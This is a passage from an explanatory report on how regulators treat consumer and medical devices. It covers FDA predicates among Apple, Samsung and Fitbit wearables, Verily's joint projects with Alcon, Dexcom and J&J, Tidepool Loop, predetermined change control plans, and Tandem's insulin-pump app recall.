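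The FDA allows a company to advertise a device while a 510(k) is pending, but not to take orders for it. Apple could take orders for the watch because the device under review was only one of the watch's features. If the FDA had refused the application, Apple could still have sold the watch, although some buyers would have paid for a feature they never received.

### How a first authorisation helps rivals

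Several large technology companies have used one another's products as predicates.

| Product | Predicate | FDA received it | FDA cleared it | Days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fitbit rhythm notifications | Apple's rhythm notifications | 30 July 2021 | 8 April 2022 | 252 |
| Samsung rhythm notifications | Apple's rhythm notifications | 2 February 2023 | 2 May 2023 | 89 |
| Apple sleep apnoea alerts | Samsung's sleep apnoea feature | 4 April 2024 | 13 September 2024 | 162 |
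| Samsung sleep apnoea feature, version 2 | Samsung's first version | 26 March 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 116 |
| Samsung hearing aid software | Apple's hearing aid software | 10 April 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 112 |

Google's Fitbit copied Apple's indications for use almost word for word. The FDA summary on Innolitics shows the two texts side by side, and the main change is that "Apple Watch" becomes "compatible consumer wrist-worn products". This made sense because it left less room for argument about whether the intended use was the same. It also meant accepting the same limits on age and diagnosis. Fitbit still had to produce its own evidence, which came from its heart study.

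Samsung was the first to get a sleep apnoea feature authorised. The FDA received its De Novo request on 31 May 2023 and granted it early in 2024, although the feature had missed its specificity target in the main study. Samsung pointed out that many people with false positives had shown signs of the disorder on at least one night. When ten of those results were no longer counted as false positives, specificity rose above the target. Changing the calculation after seeing the results is normally bad practice, but Samsung's argument had some medical merit, since those ten people had undiagnosed breathing problems and could benefit from seeing a doctor.

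Apple filed its own sleep apnoea application that April, with Samsung's product as the predicate. Samsung's feature estimates drops in blood oxygen over two nights and gives a positive or negative result. Apple's uses a motion sensor to detect breathing disturbances over 30 days and notifies the user only if it finds a problem. Despite these differences, the comparison is much sounder than the one with Viz HCM, because both products look for the same disorder in the same kind of user and give similar advice. Innolitics reproduces the FDA's summary.

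In 2026 Samsung extended its feature to the Galaxy Ring, a sensor worn on the finger. Samsung used its original watch feature as the predicate, and named Apple's product as a reference device, which supports particular points in an application. It used Apple's product and its own clinical data to support lowering the minimum age from 22 to 18. It also used the comparison with Apple's product to defend the ring's accuracy. The ring's sensitivity was 77.9%, below the original watch feature's 82.7% but above Apple's 66.3%. According to the FDA summary, the ring is substantially equivalent to Apple's product on this point.

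A company could abuse this method by choosing whichever earlier product makes its weakest figure look acceptable. If each new applicant did this, accuracy could fall slightly with every clearance. That doesn't seem to have happened with the ring, which gave far fewer false positives than Samsung's original feature.

Samsung announced the ring feature on 22 July, two days after the clearance (Kerns, 2026, *Samsung Galaxy Ring is picking up a vital new capability this year*). The feature was available by 3 November, according to *Samsung's Galaxy Ring gets FDA approval for advanced sleep apnea detection* (Dent, 2026).

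Samsung followed Apple in making software that turns ordinary earbuds into hearing aids that users adjust themselves. The predicate for Samsung's software was Apple's equivalent for its own earphones. Samsung's earbuds have a higher maximum output, about 112 decibels against 106, so the company had to address that difference in its clinical testing. It also tested the earbuds for electrical safety and skin irritation, even though they counted as an off-the-shelf platform, according to the FDA summary.

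The first company pays for the early discussions and helps to work out what evidence the FDA will want, which its competitors then know in advance. Samsung's regulatory lead over Apple in sleep apnoea lasted little more than half a year. For companies of this size the costs may roughly even out, since each has benefited from the other's earlier work. A start-up with a single product has more to lose, because a much larger rival can use its De Novo as a predicate and already has millions of watches in use.

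### Clearance outside the United States

A company that wants to sell a feature worldwide also has to apply to regulators in other countries. Apple applied for approval of its hypertension alerts in Japan on 8 April 2025 and received it on 5 November, 211 days later and eight weeks after the American clearance. Japan's regulator, the PMDA, reviewed the feature as an improved version of existing pulse-analysis software. It accepted Apple's American trial of more than 2,000 people, so the company did not have to repeat it.

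The American results may not carry over well to Japan. In the trial, the feature was about two-thirds as sensitive among people with a body mass index of 30 or less as among people with a higher index, after adjustment for other differences. Few Japanese adults have an index above 30, so the alerts may well miss a larger share of cases there. The PMDA noted the effect of weight but found no clinically significant difference by race. As a condition of approval, Apple must work with medical societies to make sure users and doctors understand what the feature can do. That could reduce false reassurance, but it won't show how many Japanese cases the feature misses.

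Samsung first sought approval for its blood pressure app in its home country, South Korea, where the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approved it in April 2020. The app estimates blood pressure from the watch's optical sensor, and users have to calibrate it with an ordinary cuff every four weeks. As with Apple's features, the approved device was the software. In October 2026 Samsung announced Korean clearance for its newer sleep apnoea function, which sorts breathing disturbances into three levels and was due to reach Korean users first (Gangwar, 2026, *Galaxy Ring and these Galaxy Watches will get improved sleep apnea detection*).

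A company that first launches a product in its home country gains real users and practice with a regulator, but approval there doesn't bind the FDA, as Samsung found with its blood pressure feature.

Huawei, the Chinese phone maker, registered a watch as a medical device, which Apple's Tim Cook had refused to do. The Watch D, which went on sale in China in December 2021, has a small pump and an inflatable strap that squeezes the wrist like a miniature cuff. These parts make it bulkier than an Apple Watch, and changes to them come under device rules. But the watch measures blood pressure directly, without regular calibration against another cuff, and Huawei could test it by methods regulators already use for home monitors. A company that wants to show people an actual blood pressure reading may find a cuff measurement easier to defend than an estimate from an optical sensor.

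Under the European Union's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis is generally at least class IIa, the second-lowest of four risk classes, so its maker needs a certificate from a notified body. The EU doesn't clear devices by comparing them with a predicate. A company may rely on clinical data from an equivalent product only if it has sufficient access to those data. Apple has little reason to give Samsung that access, so a competitor's authorisation is much less useful in Europe than in the United States.

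The EU's AI Act will add duties for devices that contain AI and need a notified body's review, including requirements for training data and human oversight. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, which are now due to start in August 2028 for AI in medical devices. Companies have more time, but products they design now may be on sale when the duties begin.

### Neuralink and the rules for implants

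Apple could keep its watch outside device regulation because a watch is harmless to wear, but a company that makes an implant can't do this. Neuralink, a start-up that Elon Musk co-founded, is developing a brain implant that lets paralysed people control a computer by thinking. A surgical robot inserts its electrodes into the brain on flexible threads thinner than a hair. Because the surgery and the implant are the main dangers, Neuralink could not submit the software alone and call the rest a general purpose computer.

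The requirements differ even before a device is first tested on a person. The PMDA describes Apple's hypertension trial as a "nonsignificant risk study", which an American company can begin once an ethics board approves it. For a trial that could seriously harm participants, the company also needs an investigational device exemption, the FDA's permission to use an unapproved device in a study.

Reuters reported in March 2023 that the FDA had refused Neuralink this permission in early 2022. According to the report, the agency was concerned about the implant's lithium battery, the possibility that the threads would move to other parts of the brain, and whether surgeons could remove the device without damaging tissue. Neuralink announced in May 2023 that it had permission for a first trial, and surgeons implanted the device in the first participant in January 2024.

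Some threads later pulled out of that participant's brain, which reduced the number of working electrodes. Neuralink restored much of the lost performance by changing its software to make better use of the remaining signals, but this did not put the threads back in place.

In January 2026 Neuralink reported that 21 people had enrolled in trials of its experimental brain implant. To sell the device in the United States, the company would probably need premarket approval, supported by evidence that the benefits last and that the implant remains safe for years.

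## Developing a device jointly with a manufacturer

Neuralink makes its own implant, but a technology firm without a factory or regulatory staff may prefer to develop a device with an established manufacturer. They design the device together, and the manufacturer usually obtains the clearance and sells it. Joint development takes more work from both firms than licensing a finished algorithm, as Google did with iCAD, because their engineers have to keep working on the same product for years.

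Verily, the life sciences company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has tried this with several manufacturers. Its three best-known projects turned out very differently.

| | Glucose-sensing contact lens | Small glucose sensor | Surgical robot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Partner | Alcon | Dexcom | Johnson & Johnson |
| Verily's contribution | Sensor and miniature electronics | Miniature electronics and software | Machine learning and data analysis |
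| Partner's contribution | Lens design and manufacturing | Sensor science, factory and sales | Surgical instruments and early robot research |
| Who held the clearance | Nobody | Dexcom | Nobody during the partnership |
| Result | On hold from 2018 | On sale as the Dexcom G7 | Partner bought Verily's share |

### The glucose-sensing contact lens

People with diabetes who take insulin have to check their blood glucose often, which used to mean pricking a finger many times a day. Google's engineers hoped to measure glucose in tears instead, using a contact lens with a wireless chip and a tiny sensor between two soft layers. A pinhole let in tear fluid. In July 2014 Alcon, then the eye-care division of the drug company Novartis, agreed to license the technology. Alcon also wanted to use the electronics to correct presbyopia, the loss of near focus that comes with age (American Academy of Ophthalmology,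 2014). Alcon's head, Jeff George, expected the lens to reach the market in less than a decade.

Alcon knew how to make contact lenses, and its partner Verily could shrink electronics. Together they built thousands of lenses and collected hundreds of thousands of measurements from people's eyes, but in November 2018 they put the glucose-sensing lens on hold. Verily's *Update on our Smart Lens program with Alcon* explained that glucose in tears did not track glucose in blood consistently enough for a medical device.

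Tears contain very little glucose, so even a small error is large compared with the amount being measured. Other molecules in the tears interfered with the sensor. Verily also had trouble getting the steady conditions a reliable reading needs. If someone's eye waters in the wind, for example, the extra fluid could dilute the glucose and lower the reading while blood glucose stays the same. A falsely high reading could be more dangerous, because a person with low blood glucose might see a normal number and take insulin.

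The project failed for scientific reasons. The companies worked together well enough to continue with two other lens projects, and their collaboration lasted about two more years. When it ended, Verily took over a liquid-crystal lens that changes focus and that wearers could switch on and off with their eyelids. In small studies, people saw better with it than with comparable multifocal lenses. Verily called the partnership fruitful and did not say why it had ended. The focusing lens does not seem to have reached the market either.

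Verily might have discovered the problem with tears for less money by studying the link between tear glucose and blood glucose without first building thousands of lenses. Scientists already knew in 2014 that this link was uncertain. But a lens may change the tears around it, so Verily probably needed at least some working prototypes to settle the question.

### Dexcom's smaller sensor

Dexcom, based in San Diego, already made continuous glucose monitors, which measure glucose through a thin sensor under the skin. Glucose there follows blood glucose much more closely than glucose in tears does. In August 2015 Dexcom agreed to develop smaller monitors with Google's life sciences division, which soon became Verily. This time Verily had a proven way of measuring glucose, so it could concentrate on the electronics that read the sensor and transmit the result.

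The companies rewrote their agreement in November 2018 and shifted their attention from their first product to a second, which they hoped to have ready by the end of 2020. The new contract didn't require either company to do any more work on the first product. A Dexcom executive told MedCity News that it might still go on sale in small markets abroad, but that nobody should expect a big American launch.

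Dexcom also no longer owed Verily royalties, according to Dexcom (2018). Instead, it paid $250 million in shares immediately and promised up to $280 million more if the work met certain goals. Verily received only $15 million of the first payment. It directed the other $235 million to Onduo, an online diabetes clinic it ran with the drug company Sanofi, as Dexcom's *Description of Amended and Restated Collaboration and License Agreement* records. Onduo was also a potential customer, and Dexcom became its preferred supplier of glucose monitors.

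Under Dexcom's *Amended and Restated Collaboration and License Agreement* (2018), Verily gave up royalties on future sales in exchange for up to $530 million. Dexcom guaranteed nearly half of that. Of the rest, $100 million depended on the second product and $175 million on sales. The agreement fixes the number of Dexcom shares in advance, so the payments would be worth more if the share price rose. The royalty rate isn't public, so it is hard to say who got the better deal.

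The published contract is unusually informative despite its many redactions. Each company paid its own development costs. Engineers from both sides checked whether Verily's finished work met the specifications, and senior executives had to accept it unanimously. If they couldn't agree, the dispute went to the two chief executives. Each company had to pay the other for long delays that were its own fault, but not for delays beyond its control, such as those caused by a slow regulator.

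Verily had more to lose from lateness. Past a certain point, each further day of delay would cut Dexcom's payment to Verily for the second product's first approval by 1/365, or about $274,000 if this was the $100 million payment. After a longer delay, Dexcom would owe nothing for that approval and wouldn't have to launch the product. Verily could earn a bonus for finishing early.

The second product became the Dexcom G7, which the FDA cleared in December 2022, about two years later than planned. The name of the "manufacturer of record" is blacked out in the published contract, but Dexcom holds the clearance, makes the G7 and sells it. This was the only one of the three projects to put a product on the market while Verily was still involved, probably because Dexcom had already solved the hardest scientific problem and had a business that depended on a better sensor. Public documents don't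 show how much of the G7's success is due to Verily's electronics.

### Verb Surgical

Johnson & Johnson (J&J) sells surgical instruments through its subsidiary Ethicon. Hospitals were buying more and more da Vinci surgical robots from a competitor, Intuitive Surgical, which also sold the instruments for them. J&J saw this as an "existential threat", and in 2012 it began developing a robot with SRI, a Californian research institute. In December 2015 J&J and Verily announced a joint company, Verb Surgical, to continue the work. Verily was to contribute machine learning and data analysis.

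The fullest account of Verb's troubles comes from a lawsuit to which Verily was not a party. In *Fortis Advisors LLC v. Johnson & Johnson*, the Delaware judge Lori Will ruled on J&J's treatment of Auris, a robotics start-up it had bought. According to her ruling (Will, 2024), Verb was two years behind schedule by late 2017 and needed $430 million before launch instead of the planned $200 million. Its engineers struggled to make the robot stitch and tie knots inside the body and to keep its arms from colliding outside it. A joint that moved more freely was also less stiff, which made the instruments harder to control.

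J&J's chief executive told investors in January 2018 that Verb was on track for a 2020 launch. That August, J&J's head of device research visited Verb and found that it still hadn't settled on a design concept. He complained of "[c]hurning and lack of focus". An internal review moved the expected launch to 2022.

J&J then bought Auris for $3.4 billion in 2019, partly in case Verb failed. Auris had a rival robot, iPlatform, and J&J made the two teams compete in test operations. It judged iPlatform more likely to succeed, but added Verb's hardware and staff to it to save some of its earlier investment. In December 2019 J&J agreed to buy Verily's share of Verb, which had no product on sale.

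Neither partner gave much of a reason for the buyout. Johnson & Johnson (2019) called the collaboration successful and spoke of advancing its vision for surgery, while Verily's chief executive said he was excited about the technology's future under J&J. The most likely explanation is that J&J wanted to combine the two robots, which would be easier if it owned both. It had also become less dependent on Verb. Sanofi had largely withdrawn from Onduo a week earlier, so this was the second partnership Verily had lost in that time, as MedTech Dive noted.

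J&J received De Novo authorisation on 22 July 2026 to market its surgical robot, Ottava, for several kinds of operation in the upper abdomen. Like Verb's robot, Ottava has arms attached to the operating table, but it is unclear how much of Verb's work it uses. Reaching authorisation took J&J more than ten years and at least two engineering teams.

Verb's problems were quite different from the contact lens's. Surgeons had been using robots for years, so nobody doubted that the basic idea could work. The engineering was slow and expensive, and one partner then bought an alternative. Will's findings show that a partner with enough money can replace a joint project before it has a chance to succeed. Blaming Verily for the delays would be unfair, because the findings do not establish whether its part of the work was late or poor.

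### Verily closes its device programme

Verily announced in August 2025 that it was closing its medical device programme and laying off staff. *Alphabet's Verily shutters medical device unit*, in Becker's Hospital Review, dates the memo to employees to 25 August. The chief executive, Stephen Gillett, praised the unit's work, including its part in the G7, but said the company's future depended on AI and data infrastructure. A spokesperson also mentioned a faster route to lasting commercial success. Verily didn't disclose how many people lost their jobs.

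The decision looks like a choice about where Alphabet's money would earn the most. Devices need factories, stocks of parts and people to investigate complaints, and Verily could sell data services without most of that. Gillett did not blame regulation or any particular product.

Verily said it would stop making medical devices and "will no longer be supporting them going forward", according to Engadget's *Alphabet's Verily closes its medical device division and lays off staff*. But Particle.news' *Alphabet's Verily Cuts Jobs, Shuts Down Long-Running Devices Program* reports that Verily would continue to support at least one device, its Numetric Watch, for customers with clinical trials under way. The watch records data in medical research, and ending support mid-trial could have ruined data that participants had spent months providing.

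G7 users had less to worry about because Dexcom, as the legal manufacturer, still had to investigate their complaints and could keep making the product.

### What a manufacturer still owes patients

A company still has some duties after it announces that it no longer supports a device. In the United States, the rules on injury reports and recalls still apply to devices it has already sold. It must keep its files on deaths and serious injuries for two years or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, even if it has stopped distributing the device. The FDA can also order the company to notify people of an unreasonable risk and, in some circumstances, to repair or replace the device or refund its price.

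European rules give patients some extra protection by requiring a manufacturer to keep its technical documents for at least ten years after it sells the last unit, or fifteen for an implant. Since January 2025, a manufacturer must also give six months' warning before it stops supplying a device if the interruption could foreseeably cause serious harm.

These rules leave a large gap, because a company generally doesn't have to keep making spare parts, improving the software or running a server indefinitely. If a home monitor sends a patient's readings to her doctor through the manufacturer's server and the company turns that server off, the monitor may still measure accurately but become useless to the doctor. A responsible company would warn clinics early, let them download their records, and keep the service running until patients had a replacement.

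The problem is worse for implants. When the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants, some blind people could no longer get the devices in their eyes repaired. A bankrupt company may have nobody left to perform even the duties the law imposes. Alphabet can easily afford to keep a few people answering complaints, so Verily's former customers are in a much better position than those of a failed start-up.

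### Tidepool Loop

Tidepool, the non-profit in the FDA's Pre-Cert pilot, had the opposite problem to Verily's contact lens team. It had working, FDA-cleared software but no pump to use it with.

Its app, Tidepool Loop, grew out of software that people with diabetes had written for themselves. Automated insulin delivery needs a sensor to measure glucose, a controller to set the dose and a pump to deliver it. The controller predicts future glucose levels and adjusts the flow of insulin. The original Loop users connected these parts without waiting for a manufacturer, often using older pumps and a small radio device called a RileyLink.

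Tidepool decided in 2018 to take Loop through FDA review. Its evidence included an independent research centre's observational study of people already using the software. Tidepool also reports hundreds of code reviews and thousands of tests. The FDA cleared the app in January 2023.

By then the FDA had made this kind of product much easier to authorise. It used to review an automated insulin system as one fixed combination, so a company that wanted to use a different sensor might need new approval for the whole system. In 2018 and 2019 the agency created three class II categories for parts that can work with other companies' products.

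| Part | FDA category | Main requirements |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor | Integrated continuous glucose monitor (iCGM) | Meet set accuracy limits at low, normal and high glucose levels, and send readings securely |
| Pump | Alternate controller enabled (ACE) pump | Deliver doses accurately, accept commands securely, and remain safe if the connection fails |
| Controller | Interoperable automated glycemic controller (iAGC) | Calculate safe doses from compatible sensors and communicate reliably with compatible pumps |

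The accuracy limits for sensors are an important safeguard, because if a sensor wrongly reports high glucose, even a perfectly written algorithm may deliver a dangerous amount of insulin. By contrast, the special controls for Apple's heart features set no minimum accuracy.

But the categories only permit companies to connect their products, and don't require a pump maker to let another developer's software control its pump. Tidepool had expected to work with Medtronic and Insulet, two large pump makers, but both arrangements collapsed. Medtronic and Tidepool agreed to stop developing a compatible pump, while Insulet was putting its resources into its own system, Omnipod 5, according to DiabetesWise. This is understandable from the pump makers' side, since both had their own automated systems and Tidepool's app would have replaced the part that users deal with every day.

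Tidepool next partnered with DEKA, a research company founded by the inventor Dean Kamen. In March 2024 the FDA cleared DEKA's twiist, an insulin system with an algorithm based on Tidepool Loop. A third company, Sequel Med Tech, was to sell it. The clearance covered use with any sensor in the iCGM category, but the companies still had to make each sensor work with twiist. A year later, Sequel announced that the first sensor would be Abbott's FreeStyle Libre 3 Plus, as Fierce Biotech's *Sequel Med Tech connects twiist insulin pump to Abbott's CGM* reported.

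Sequel launched twiist in the United States in the summer of 2025, about two and a half years after the FDA cleared Tidepool's app. The launch was limited at first, and HME News' *Sequel Med Tech's twiist now available nationwide* later reported broad availability. The delay was mainly a failure of cooperation, since the FDA had already accepted the software. The wait may have been hard on some users, who could use another automated system or an unofficial version of Loop but not the authorised app they wanted.

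DEKA files with the FDA for the twiist system, including for a modified version in 2026. Tidepool therefore reached patients partly by giving up the role of legal manufacturer of the product they use. That seems a reasonable trade for a non-profit with no pump factory, but it makes Tidepool dependent on DEKA's priorities.

### Contract terms that matter

A technology firm needs to settle who may use the data before patients start producing any. If a software partner wants to improve an algorithm with millions of glucose readings collected by a sensor maker, but the contract covers only patents and code, the sensor maker may refuse or may lack patients' permission to share them. The Dexcom agreement counts clinical test data as know-how and divides ownership of know-how and inventions by subject. It also required each company to show the other any scientific results about the products at least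 30 days before publishing them. A firm that depends on its partner for data may have nothing to submit if the partnership ends. Tidepool was lucky that many people were already using Loop and that an independent centre could study them.

Deciding who controls changes is just as important. Dexcom and Verily both had to sign any change to their development plan, and Verily needed Dexcom's permission to use outside software that could restrict Dexcom's rights. Once Verily had finished its part, further design changes required a new agreement, presumably at a new price. This protected Verily from open-ended requests, but a device maker in Dexcom's position should estimate the cost of later changes before signing. With a system like twiist, any of several companies might want to change its own part, and a phone update can also disrupt the app. The contract should specify who must give notice,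 who repeats the tests, and who can delay a release.

Partners need deadlines for passing on complaints, because a legal manufacturer may have only 30 days to report an injury. If a twiist user has a severe low and calls Tidepool, whose name is on the system, the cause could be a wrong reading from Abbott's sensor, a bad dose from the algorithm or a fault in DEKA's pump. Finding it may take weeks if each company investigates only its own part. Tidepool should pass on the complaint within a day or two, and the others should have to share their device logs.

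Under its contract with Verily, Dexcom could send Verily failed components for examination and ask for a plan to fix a design defect. If the companies couldn't agree on terms, Verily might have to hand over certain materials so that Dexcom could make the repair itself. Starting three years after a product's launch, Verily could choose to hand over materials instead of providing that support. The contract also called for a separate quality agreement, where companies usually set out how they will handle complaints.

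Exclusivity can be risky for the technology firm. Dexcom's contract restricted Verily from developing certain products outside the partnership but let Dexcom continue with other products of its own. Verily got some protection in return, because sales of certain alternative Dexcom products counted towards its sales payments, so Dexcom would have gained less by replacing the joint product with a similar one. It isn't public whether Verb's contract included similar protection, but J&J was able to buy a competing robot while Verily was still its partner.

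An obligation to make an effort can help if it is specific. J&J had promised the owners of Auris to support iPlatform as it would one of its own priority devices, with extra payments if the robot reached certain regulatory goals. Will found that J&J broke this promise by making iPlatform compete and merge with Verb, and that it saw the resulting delays as a way to avoid paying. She awarded the former shareholders more than $1 billion. According to Stempel's *Johnson & Johnson's $1 billion loss from robotics takeover reduced* (2026), Delaware's highest court set aside part of the award in January 2026. But Arnold & Porter's *Lessons from Johnson and Johnson v Fortis* (2026) notes that J&J still wasn't free to put short-term profit ahead of the agreed goals. The Dexcom contract has a similar safeguard, which barred anyone from considering Dexcom's payments to Verily when deciding how much effort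 Dexcom owed a product.

Companies should also agree in advance how one of them can leave, because a lawsuit may compensate shareholders years later but doesn't give patients a working device. Most of Dexcom's licences to Verily's technology continue after their contract ends, though some stop being exclusive. The contract cites a section of American bankruptcy law that helps a licensee keep using technology if its owner goes bankrupt. Verily also agreed to help Dexcom arrange terms with two principal suppliers, which would make it easier to get parts without Verily. A smaller technology firm should ask for equivalent rights, including access to the clinical data and enough time to find another manufacturer. Tidepool needed more than two years to get its algorithm to patients after its first plans for a pump fell through.

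## Changing software after clearance

Before every release, a device's legal manufacturer has to decide whether the FDA must review the change first. The manufacturer can document the change in its own records and release it, rely on a change plan that the FDA has already authorised, or file a new 510(k) and wait for clearance.

The FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains how to choose. By law, a company needs a new 510(k) if a change could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The company applies this test itself, and the FDA may learn of its reasoning only when an inspector asks for the records. The guidance suggests four questions, in this order:

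1. Does the change only strengthen security, with no other effect on the device? If so, the company can probably just document it.
2. Does it only bring the software back to the specification that the FDA last cleared? If so, documentation is again likely to be enough.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared version doesn't control, or require a new or altered safeguard against such harm? If so, the company probably needs a new 510(k).
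4. Could it significantly affect how well the device does its clinical job? If so, it probably needs a new 510(k).

Improvements count as effects too. A company that changes its software to make the device much safer will probably have to file, even if the new version passes every test. One reason to require this is that the company may be wrong about whether the change is an improvement.

Two of the FDA's examples show how fine the distinctions can be. In both, a surgical robot stops when its position sensors disagree, and the manufacturer wants fewer false stops. The manufacturer needs a new 510(k) if it lets the instrument's tip move further before the robot stops. If it instead calculates the movement more accurately and keeps the old limit, the change passes the third question.

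The company has to compare each new version with the one the FDA last cleared, so a series of minor adjustments to an alarm could eventually require a filing even though none of them required one alone.

### Three changes to one app

Suppose the heart-rate company from the earlier example has clearance to warn adults about possible atrial fibrillation and now wants to make three changes.

| Change | Likely route | Reason |
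| --- | --- | --- |
| Turn the blue background green | Document it | No effect on clinical use |
| Retrain the model that detects arrhythmias | Use an authorised plan if it covers the change, otherwise file | Different people may get warnings |
| Offer the warnings to teenagers | File | The cleared label covers only adults |

A change of background colour is easy to assess. The FDA gives the similar example of adding a new company logo to every screen, which may involve many pieces of code but doesn't affect patients. The assessment could be different if the colour carried information. If a designer changed a red warning to pale grey to match the rest of the app, users might overlook it, and the change would weaken a safeguard against a missed arrhythmia.

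The retrained model is harder to judge because it can catch more cases while also sending more false warnings. Suppose sensitivity rises from 90% to 94% while specificity falls from 99% to 98%. Among 10,000 users, of whom 100 have atrial fibrillation, the app would catch 94 cases instead of 90, but would send 198 false warnings instead of 99. The FDA says that a change to an arrhythmia detector's sensitivity and specificity needs a new 510(k), unless the company has an authorised plan for the change.

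Offering the app to teenagers might not require new code. In that case, a companion FDA guidance that covers labelling, *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Change*, would apply. The company would need evidence from teenagers because their heart rate often varies noticeably with their breathing, which might set off false warnings.

If the team finishes all three changes in the same week, it can release the new background immediately, as long as the background works without the other two changes.

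Whether the team should file for the loose-watch fix depends on what the cleared specification said, often years earlier. If it said that the app would work on a loose watch, and a bug prevented this, the fix restores the app to its specification and the team can document it without filing. If the specification never mentioned loose watches, the fix probably adds a safeguard against serious harm, and the team should file. The same code could reach users in days if the team only documents it, or in months if the team files.

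### Apple's plan for its hypertension alerts

A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a company get advance permission for changes that would otherwise need a new submission. The FDA proposed the idea for AI software in 2019. Congress gave it an explicit legal basis in December 2022, when section 3308 of the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act added section 515C to the device law. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, recommends that a plan for AI software describe the changes, set out how the company will develop, test and release them, and assess their benefits and risks.

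Apple's hypertension feature came with such a plan when the FDA cleared it in September 2025. The FDA's public summary lists what Apple may change:

- It may retrain the model and adjust its basic settings.
- It may alter how the software takes in and processes the pulse signal, and give the model demographic information about the user.
- It may store the model's numbers less precisely, which generally makes a model smaller and faster.
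- It may change the rule for sending an alert, or reduce the amount of data the feature needs before it can send one.

Before releasing such a change, Apple must show that the new version is non-inferior to the first release, meaning that if it performs worse, the difference is within an agreed margin. The plan has two tests for this.

| | One-watch test | Two-watch test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it checks | Updated feature | Updated feature on an updated watch platform |
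| What participants do | Wear one watch on their preferred wrist | Wear a watch on each wrist for 30 days and swap them on day 15 |
| Comparison | First release | First release |

When only the software changes, Apple can presumably run the old and new versions on the same recordings. That doesn't work for a new sensor, because recordings from an old watch can't show what the new sensor would have picked up. Participants therefore wear an old and a new watch at the same time, one on each wrist. People move one hand more than the other, so Apple assigns the watches to wrists at random and has everyone swap them halfway through.

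Comparing every update with the first release prevents a slow decline. If each version only had to come within, say, two percentage points of the previous one (the public summary doesn't give the real margin), five updates could reduce the feature's sensitivity from 41% to 31%. Similarly, a competitor that uses a device with a PCCP as its predicate must compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan.

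Apple's plan requires it to train, tune and lock each version of the model before release, so the model can't keep learning from users once it is on their watches. The FDA's guidance does allow for automatic updates, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) notes that a plan may let software adapt to a particular hospital or patient. But a locked model is easier to investigate after a complaint, because engineers can reproduce what it did.

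Changes under a PCCP must also stay within the device's intended use and generally within its indications, as Ballard Spahr explains. Apple couldn't use its plan to offer the alerts to teenagers or pregnant women, or to start displaying blood pressure readings. If it released a significant change without running an agreed test, it would need a new 510(k), and selling the new version without one would be illegal.

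The plan may not let Apple accept more false alerts to miss fewer cases, the trade-off that hypertension researcher Jordana Cohen wants. Apple may change the alert rule, but lowering the threshold on the same model would reduce specificity. If the non-inferiority test covers specificity, as seems likely, Apple would need a better model or a wide margin.

Apple must tell users about each change by updating the instructions to describe it, the data and methods behind it, how Apple tested it and how well the feature now performs. Researchers and doctors may find this useful, but few watch owners are likely to read it.

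According to *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025), the FDA wants a plan to cover a limited number of specific changes, not everything a company might want to do later, and a poor inspection record on design controls may count against a company that asks for one. The FDA thus gives some weight to how well a company is run, as Pre-Cert was supposed to do, but it still reviews the product.

### Phone updates and missed alerts

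Unlike Apple, which updates its own watch, the makers of diabetes apps depend on phones that other companies update. Many people with diabetes rely on a phone alert to wake them if their glucose falls dangerously low at night, and they could die if the alert fails to sound.

On 5 February 2025 the FDA (2025) warned that some users of glucose monitors, insulin pumps and automated insulin systems had not received or heard such alerts. It gave three kinds of cause:

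- The phone's settings could block an alert, for example through "do not disturb" mode, or the phone could put an app to sleep after a period without use.
- Connecting earphones or a car's audio system could change the volume of alerts or stop them.
- The user could install a new version of the operating system that the medical app didn't yet support.

The FDA had received reports of cases that may have contributed to serious harm, including death, according to the American Hospital Association (2025). The warning didn't include the total number of cases, the number that followed a system update, or the number that had a simpler cause such as a muted phone.

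The FDA advised patients to turn off automatic updates to the phone's operating system and check the device maker's website before installing a new version. It also advised them to test their alerts after every update or new accessory, and to check the settings at least once a month. This is sensible advice for avoiding missed alerts, but it asks a lot of patients and conflicts with the usual advice to install security updates promptly. Leaving a known security hole unpatched is dangerous on a phone that can send commands to an insulin pump. The FDA acknowledged that security updates can change alert settings, but didn't say how patients should weigh the risk of missed alerts against the risk of delaying an update.

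The FDA said it was working with device makers to make sure they continuously test phone and app settings that might affect alerts, and quickly tell users about any new recommendations. Apple and Google already give app developers early versions of major system updates to test. Apple also lets approved apps send critical alerts, which sound even when the phone is muted.

However, neither Apple nor Google seems to have announced its own programme for testing system updates with other companies' medical apps. Both could afford one, but device law gives them little reason to set it up. They could run the most widely used diabetes apps on each test version and, if an app had a problem, hold back the update from affected phones until the app's maker had fixed it.

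### Tandem's insulin pump app

A device maker can also cause this kind of failure with its own update. Tandem Diabetes Care makes the t:slim X2 insulin pump, which connects to an iPhone app called t:connect. On 12 February 2024 Tandem released version 2.7 of the app. The FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect* describes what went wrong:

1. The app sometimes crashed.
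2. The iPhone's operating system automatically restarted it, and it could then crash again.
3. The repeated restarts caused excessive Bluetooth communication with the pump, which could drain the pump's battery.
4. If the battery ran out, the pump shut down and stopped delivering insulin.

Without insulin, a user's blood sugar can rise until they develop diabetic ketoacidosis, which can be fatal. Restarting a crashed medical app normally helps, since the user may be relying on it, but here it caused the pump to fail.

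Tandem began a recall on 18 March and told customers on 26 March to install version 2.7.1. The recall covered 85,863 devices in the United States, and the FDA put it in class I, the most serious category. By 15 April there had been 224 reported injuries and no reported deaths.

Tandem Diabetes Care (2024) acknowledged in August that some customers' batteries continued to drain after they installed the first fix. Tandem released version 2.8.2 on 20 August to correct the problem, more than six months after the faulty update. In the meantime, it advised users to charge the pump for 10 to 15 minutes every day.

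In its August announcement, Tandem reported 107 confirmed adverse events, including two hospitalisations, compared with the FDA's 224 reports. Tandem counted only cases with confirmed high blood sugar or a need for medical intervention, which probably explains much of the difference.

A gradual release might have limited the harm if Tandem had watched for crashes and falling battery levels, which it could have detected before anyone was hurt. Injury reports alone would have been too sparse. The 224 reports amount to about one for every 380 devices, so if Tandem had first sent the update to 1% of these users, or about 860 people, it might have seen only two injuries in two months, which could easily have looked like chance.

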